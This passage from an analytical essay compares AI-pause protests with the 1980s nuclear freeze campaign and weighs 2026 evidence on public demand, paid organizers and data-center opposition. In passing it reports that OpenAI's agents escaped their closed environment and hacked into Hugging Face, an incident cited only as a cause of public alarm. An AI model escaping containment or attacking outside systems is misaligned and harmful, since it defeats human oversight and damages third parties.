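Maar adds two causes. Politicians used the popular word "freeze" to win votes while weakening what it meant, and in 1983 Reagan offered frightened voters a different kind of protection by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. James Cicconi, a White House aide, had argued in a 1982 memo that the administration couldn't win over much of the movement unless it too adopted the word "freeze".

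Wittner puts more weight on defeats. The Senate rejected the freeze, Reagan never negotiated one and won re-election, and news coverage fell quickly after 1983. Cortright writes that activists had turned mostly to local events after the marches and referendums of 1982, so the re-election can't have started the decline. The loss of coverage could be a cause or a result of the decline, since fewer big marches give reporters less to write about.

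Part of the decline reflected activists' shift to electoral work and lobbying. In 1984, an election group called Freeze Voter had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, according to Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015). Others lobbied against the MX missile, and later in the decade they persuaded Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests. Cortright uses this record to dispute Maar's view that the 1984 election irreparably damaged the campaign. Forsberg said in 1987 that local activity was continuing without national media attention, as it had in 1980 and 1981. Cortright and Forsberg had both helped lead the movement and had reasons to think it was still alive, but Freeze Voter's 20,000 volunteers are substantial evidence for their view.

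### How far the comparison with AI holds

The freeze would have stopped new weapons and left existing ones in place, much as a pause would stop more capable AI systems and leave existing ones in use. Public support also seems to depend on similar conditions. Americans backed only a freeze that bound the Soviet Union too, and many wanted proof that the Soviets were complying. In 1984, 82% opposed disarming alone. For the same reason, the most popular version of a pause is probably a treaty that also binds China.

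But the freeze polls are much better evidence of support for the campaign's demand than most AI polls are, because they asked about a freeze, while most AI polls ask whether development is too fast. The referendums then confirmed the freeze polls. AI campaigners could hold similar votes in a few towns. A nonbinding vote on a treaty would cost little, and the petition drive would help them find sympathizers to invite to a march.

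Nuclear weapons were also a more familiar danger than AI. Americans knew what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and thousands of warheads were ready to launch. Only a third of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, and they have to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet. This difference favors the low-demand explanation.

Having a known enemy, the Soviet Union, both helped and hurt the freeze campaign. A deal needed only two governments, which already had years of experience negotiating arms treaties. But 85% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was hostile and untrustworthy, and Reagan claimed without good evidence that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. An AI treaty would have to cover more companies and possibly more countries, so it is harder to explain on a protest sign.

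Churches gave the freeze its largest advantage in organizing. Colwell and Bond found that religious people were the only large constituency of American peace groups. A minister who supported the freeze could speak to the same few hundred people every Sunday, and they already knew one another and had a building to meet in. PauseAI's local groups have to find their members one at a time. Even if the public feared AI as much as it feared nuclear war in the early 1980s, these groups would probably still have drawn far fewer people than the freeze did. This favors low spending on organizing over low public demand as the explanation for small AI protests.

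Finally, Reagan gave the freeze campaign a single person to oppose. Many people joined partly because they disliked his other policies, and Democrats in Congress took up the issue partly because it hurt him. Opposition to Reagan brought in voters and volunteers, but it also turned a specific proposal about weapons into a general protest against the government. AI protesters divide their attention among several companies, and a bipartisan group like PauseAI US cannot draw on much of the anger that helped bring people to the Central Park rally.

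## What happened in 2026 when concern rose and paid organizers were hired

In 2026 public alarm about AI jumped, a new group began paying people to organize protests, and hundreds of local groups fought data centers without much foundation money. These events are only rough tests of the two explanations, because none was a controlled experiment and they overlapped in time, so their effects are hard to separate.

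The results are mixed. The October walkouts arranged by paid organizers are the best sign so far that money can get people to protest over AI. But the data center groups suggest that people will organize with little money when an issue matters enough to them, and they have mostly not done that for a pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | March in San Francisco | 200 to 400 people |
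| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | PauseAI sign-ups double to about 100 a week |
| 28 August | Irreplaceable launches | |
| September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 681 PauseAI sign-ups in one week |
| 17 September | March in San Francisco | about two dozen people |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable's campus walkouts | no reliable total |
| 14 November | Protest in San Francisco | about 150 people |
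| 21 November | March in London | "hundreds" |

### Two shocks and a surge of volunteers

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a British feature article reposted on the site Formosa Deportiva. These numbers presumably come from PauseAI, which benefits from looking popular, but they fit its earlier report of about 200 applications a month, or about 50 a week. Sign-ups in the week of the warning were nearly 14 times that normal rate.

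Crowds did not grow nearly as much. After Coxon resigned, Stop the AI Race held two protests in San Francisco, and both were smaller than its July march, which took place before the attack was public.

But comparing these growth rates is misleading, because the sign-ups came from everywhere PauseAI works and each crowd gathered in one city. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so 681 sign-ups is an average of 40 per country. Suppose sign-ups stayed at 100 a week from the attack until the London march on 21 November, except in Coxon's week. Over those 18 weeks, about 2,400 people would have signed up, roughly 1,500 more than usual. If a fifth of the extra volunteers lived near London and half of those marched, they would have added about 150 people to the crowd. If both shares were a tenth, they would have added 15. Either increase could go unnoticed when a crowd is reported only as "hundreds".

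The surge in volunteers was too small to produce a crowd of thousands by itself, which suggests the public is not ready to march. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* says Coxon's post about his resignation went fully viral, but at most 681 of the people who saw it volunteered for PauseAI that week. By comparison, more than a million Americans marched within six weeks of the Parkland shooting.

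However, the Parkland survivors told people when and where to go. Coxon warned about AI without calling a march, and most people who read his warning had probably never heard of PauseAI.

### Why the new volunteers didn't fill the marches

Some of the 681 probably signed up while alarmed by the news and felt calmer by the weekend. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so some may have signed up because of a protest rather than Coxon.

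Other people did become much more committed. Maxime Fournes says many existing volunteers suddenly decided to give PauseAI far more of their time. The feature article also follows Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after hearing about the attack and the resignation. She had never taken direct action before. In October she filmed two other members shouting and unfurling a banner at a tech industry dinner in a London hotel, where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. Her group of four took a bigger risk than most marchers do, but a count of marchers would not include them.

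A shortage of staff could also explain much of the gap. Welcoming 681 applicants at two hours each would take 1,362 hours, or nearly seven weeks for five people doing nothing else. That is most of the time between Coxon's resignation and the November marches. PauseAI had too little money to hire many people.

Lack of time explains the small September crowd in San Francisco better than it explains the small November crowds. The organizers called the September march at short notice, but by November they had had about two months. March for Our Lives needed less time than that, although the gun control movement was already much bigger than the AI protest movement.

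Joseph Miller, who has suspended his doctorate to run PauseAI UK, says that handing out flyers outside Brixton tube station in London was "the easiest flyering we've ever done", with someone coming up to talk every few minutes. This is some evidence of public demand, but many of these people wanted to talk about children losing the ability to think or colleagues doing sloppy work with AI, and stopping to chat doesn't show that a person would march for a pause.

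Miller's change of plans also complicates the test. If he is putting more hours into PauseAI UK than he did as a student, organizing effort in London rose along with concern, and a larger march there would not have shown that concern alone was responsible.

The alarm also helped people who work with politicians. Zvi quotes an article by Matt Stieb in which Nate Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, says he planned a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress and at least six came through with urgent questions. A funder could reasonably conclude that a shock also makes work with politicians more valuable, and that organizations with staff already in Washington are best placed to take advantage of the shock.

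The jump in concern slightly favors the low-demand explanation. The most frightening AI news of the year did not produce a large march, even in San Francisco, where many people know about AI. The unused volunteers are the main reason this evidence isn't stronger. Attendance records would make this test much more informative. If 300 of the 681 had come to an event by the end of November, low commitment was not the main problem, but it probably was if only 20 had come even after a phone call from an organizer.

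### Irreplaceable's paid organizers

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August with veterans of climate groups including Sunrise and 350.org. Protos reports that it was recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 American colleges in October. Each paid organizer was to look after about a dozen important campuses, contact large numbers of people, find political partners and run a program for online creators.

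Irreplaceable demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". It wants ordinary Americans to decide how companies use AI, an economy that doesn't benefit only AI companies, and a halt to AI systems that could threaten human existence. Its careers page describes the last aim as preventing the development of dangerous superintelligence. This overlaps a lot with what PauseAI wants, but Irreplaceable's website puts jobs, children's safety and electricity bills first.

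The campaign may not have been very expensive. If each organizer covered a dozen campuses, 100 campuses would take about nine organizers. Paying all nine the reported $2,000 a week for the eight weeks between the launch and the walkouts would cost $144,000, nearly three quarters of what PauseAI spends in an average year. The true cost is unknown, since the group may have hired fewer organizers at first and must also have paid for other things.

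The walkouts took place on Tuesday 20 October. Shortly before, Irreplaceable expected students from more than 50 campuses to take part, according to FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* also reports more than 50 expected locations. This is about half the original target, though campaigns often announce ambitious targets to attract volunteers.

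The number of students who took part is much harder to establish. TGCOM24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico*, an Italian news article, reports thousands of students and protests in 31 states but gives no source for either number. Local coverage confirms that walkouts took place but doesn't give crowd sizes. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) lists seven universities that organizers expected to join, including Harvard and MIT. The station's report on the day, *From classrooms to State House* (2026), says that "some students walked out" and that demonstrators went on to the Massachusetts State House. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes three walkouts in Colorado.

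At 30 to 100 students per campus, 50 campuses would have had 1,500 to 5,000 students in total. Even the low figure is well above the highest count for any single march for an AI pause, although the students were spread over 50 places. A group less than eight weeks old may therefore have brought out more people in one day than PauseAI had in three years of separate marches.

This moderately favors the low-investment explanation, because somebody paid organizers and protests then appeared on dozens of campuses that had probably never had one about AI. A reliable headcount would make the evidence much stronger. Coxon's resignation between the launch and the walkouts also weakens it, because students who had just heard that AI might kill everyone by 2030 were presumably easier to recruit than they would have been in the spring.

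Campuses are also unusually good places to organize, as schools were for the climate strikes. Paid organizers in a suburb might achieve much less for the same money.

Some of Irreplaceable's partners brought their own members. At Florida A&M University, students organized with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, and were mostly worried about AI surveillance. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston rally, where the president of the state teachers' association spoke against too much technology in schools. So paying organizers was only part of what it took to bring these people out.

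It is also unclear how many participants wanted a pause. Irreplaceable called for a freeze on AI development until the public has a say in it, and TGCOM24 mentions signs calling for a pause in frontier training. But the organizer at the Colorado School of Mines talked about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers. The organizer of the Denver rally asked for a freeze on AI, as well as a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers.

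Other students protested without any sign of a national organizer. On the day of the walkouts, a few dozen students at San Diego State University marched against their university system's contract with OpenAI. The system had just renewed the contract for $39 million while its campuses were short of money. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) doesn't mention Irreplaceable, though the shared date suggests there may have been a connection.

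A clearer case is New Haven, Connecticut, where nearly 200 students walked out of one arts school in November, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). The school had used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, which upset him. He contacted a fellow student, Ash Emka, and they planned a petition and then the walkout. The two teenagers' walkout drew about as many people as Stop the AI Race did in San Francisco in March.

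The New Haven walkout suggests that a paid organizer matters less when people share a specific grievance and see each other every day. But the protest was about one school's poster, and the students could expect the principal to hear them. Nobody knows how many would have walked out to demand an international treaty.

### The charge of astroturfing

Protos calls Irreplaceable's campaign "ostensibly grassroots" and says that a skeptic called it astroturfing. The group names an Education Fund and an Action Fund on its privacy page, but names no donors on its public pages. Protos traces the group to the Center for AI Safety, where Irreplaceable's strategist Jeremy Ornstein also works, and cites the founder of an AI safety fellowship, who said the group originated there.

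Irreplaceable doesn't seem to have publicly replied to the charge. Its website calls it "a people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans", the kind of language critics find misleading when donors are anonymous.

The nearest thing to a defense comes from someone else, Johnston (2026), whose *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* looks at similar attacks on people who warned about AI after Coxon's resignation. He argues that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the story of a paid influence campaign for their own reasons, though he concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI and that powerful interest groups deserve skepticism. Even if he is right about the critics' motives, they can still be right that a group hides its donors.

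The charge of astroturfing is partly fair. Irreplaceable should say who funds it, especially since it wants to take decisions about AI away from a few rich people. But it advertised its paid jobs openly, and unions and climate groups normally hire organizers too. There is no evidence that it paid students to walk out, and the students reporters interviewed had their own complaints about AI. The term would fit better if the students had not held these views.

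Secrecy about the donors also makes the walkouts less useful as evidence. If Irreplaceable published its spending and a headcount for each campus, other funders could work out what an extra protester costs.

Humans in Control, like Irreplaceable, has hired from the climate movement. Jon Warnow, who co-founded 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March, became its executive director on 10 August, according to *Announcing Humans in Control*. The announcement says the group now needs to build and manage a grassroots organization over several years. Several years is a long time for people who expect superintelligence soon, but AI groups are starting to get the kind of experienced organizers that Sunrise had from the beginning. Humans in Control will be a useful comparison with Irreplaceable because it is building local teams instead of preparing for one day of action.

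### Data center opponents

The Climate Emergency Fund's figure of 833 local groups opposing data centers comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs. Stan (2026) gives the same number in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active groups more than doubled in the first three months of the year, with groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch sells the full report, so its definition of an active group is not freely available, and the count might treat a Facebook page with a dozen members the same as an association with a lawyer.

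The growth may not have lasted. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports a later Data Center Watch estimate of 843 groups, only ten more. The count doubled in one quarter and then rose by about 1%, which could reflect real growth that then slowed, or researchers finding many existing groups at once.

Local groups opposing data centers far outnumber AI safety groups. PauseAI US has founded more than 50 local groups, and there are about 16 data center groups for each one. Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, and another 45 worth $68 billion between April and June.

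The crowds at data center protests look less impressive. Tom's Hardware reports 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July, but gives no attendance figures. If each had 30 people, the total was about 4,300. In May, hundreds of people gathered at Utah's Capitol to oppose a 16,000-hectare project called Stratos, according to *Les opposants aux centres de données ont bloqué ou retardé 75 projets* (2026). That crowd was about the size of London's AI marches. So far, the data center movement is big because it has many small protests.

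Most of this growth happened without large grants. The Climate Emergency Fund writes in Common Dreams that the groups came from "neighbors and unlikely allies in church basements and county planning hearings" rather than from a funder's strategy. It says they lack staff, trainers and money for lawsuits. The fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups planning campaigns about data centers and AI, but most of the groups probably formed before any of this money reached them.

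The Daily Wire's *Left wing foreign billionaires fund groups trying to cripple AI infrastructure* disputes this account. The conservative outlet reports that the movement received more than $39 million from foreign billionaires, according to the American Energy Institute, an energy advocacy group. The main recipients were large national organizations such as 350.org, Indivisible and the Sierra Club, which The Daily Wire says pass money on to local affiliates. But these organizations also work on many other issues. Split evenly among 833 groups, $39 million would be about $47,000 each, and there is no evidence that most local groups got nearly that much. A better rebuttal would list the grants that particular local groups received before their first protest.

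The data center groups are therefore evidence against the idea that protest over AI needs big donors, and moderate evidence that the pause marches are small because demand is low. Americans who cared enough about a data center near their homes organized without waiting for a grant. Far fewer did so for a pause, even though polls suggest that tens of millions are worried about AI.

Low demand for a pause could explain this difference, but so could the fact that a data center is much easier to organize against. Fournes calls it a "very physical, concrete object of protest". The county sets a date for the hearing, and forty angry residents in the room may change the vote. Those residents would also get most of the benefit of winning, unlike supporters of a pause.

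Existing organizations can also gain supporters quickly when a local threat appears. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that usually defends countryside from development, says its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centers in Scotland. The charity already had a name and a director when the plans emerged. Its director calls the work "a campaign of nerds" because supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests.

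None of this shows much demand for a pause. People who fight a data center near their homes may accept data centers elsewhere and use chatbots every day. These campaigns often focus on water, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some AI safety advocates think fears about water use are greatly exaggerated, which makes it awkward for the two groups to protest together. The article also warns that activists may lose interest in wider questions about AI once they have stopped the project near them.

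Some politicians are trying to join the two causes. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. A national ban would slow the development of frontier AI, so people could end up supporting something close to a pause because of their electricity bills. To find out whether they would march for one, organizers could invite members of a few groups that have already won their local fights to a march about AI in general, and count how many come.
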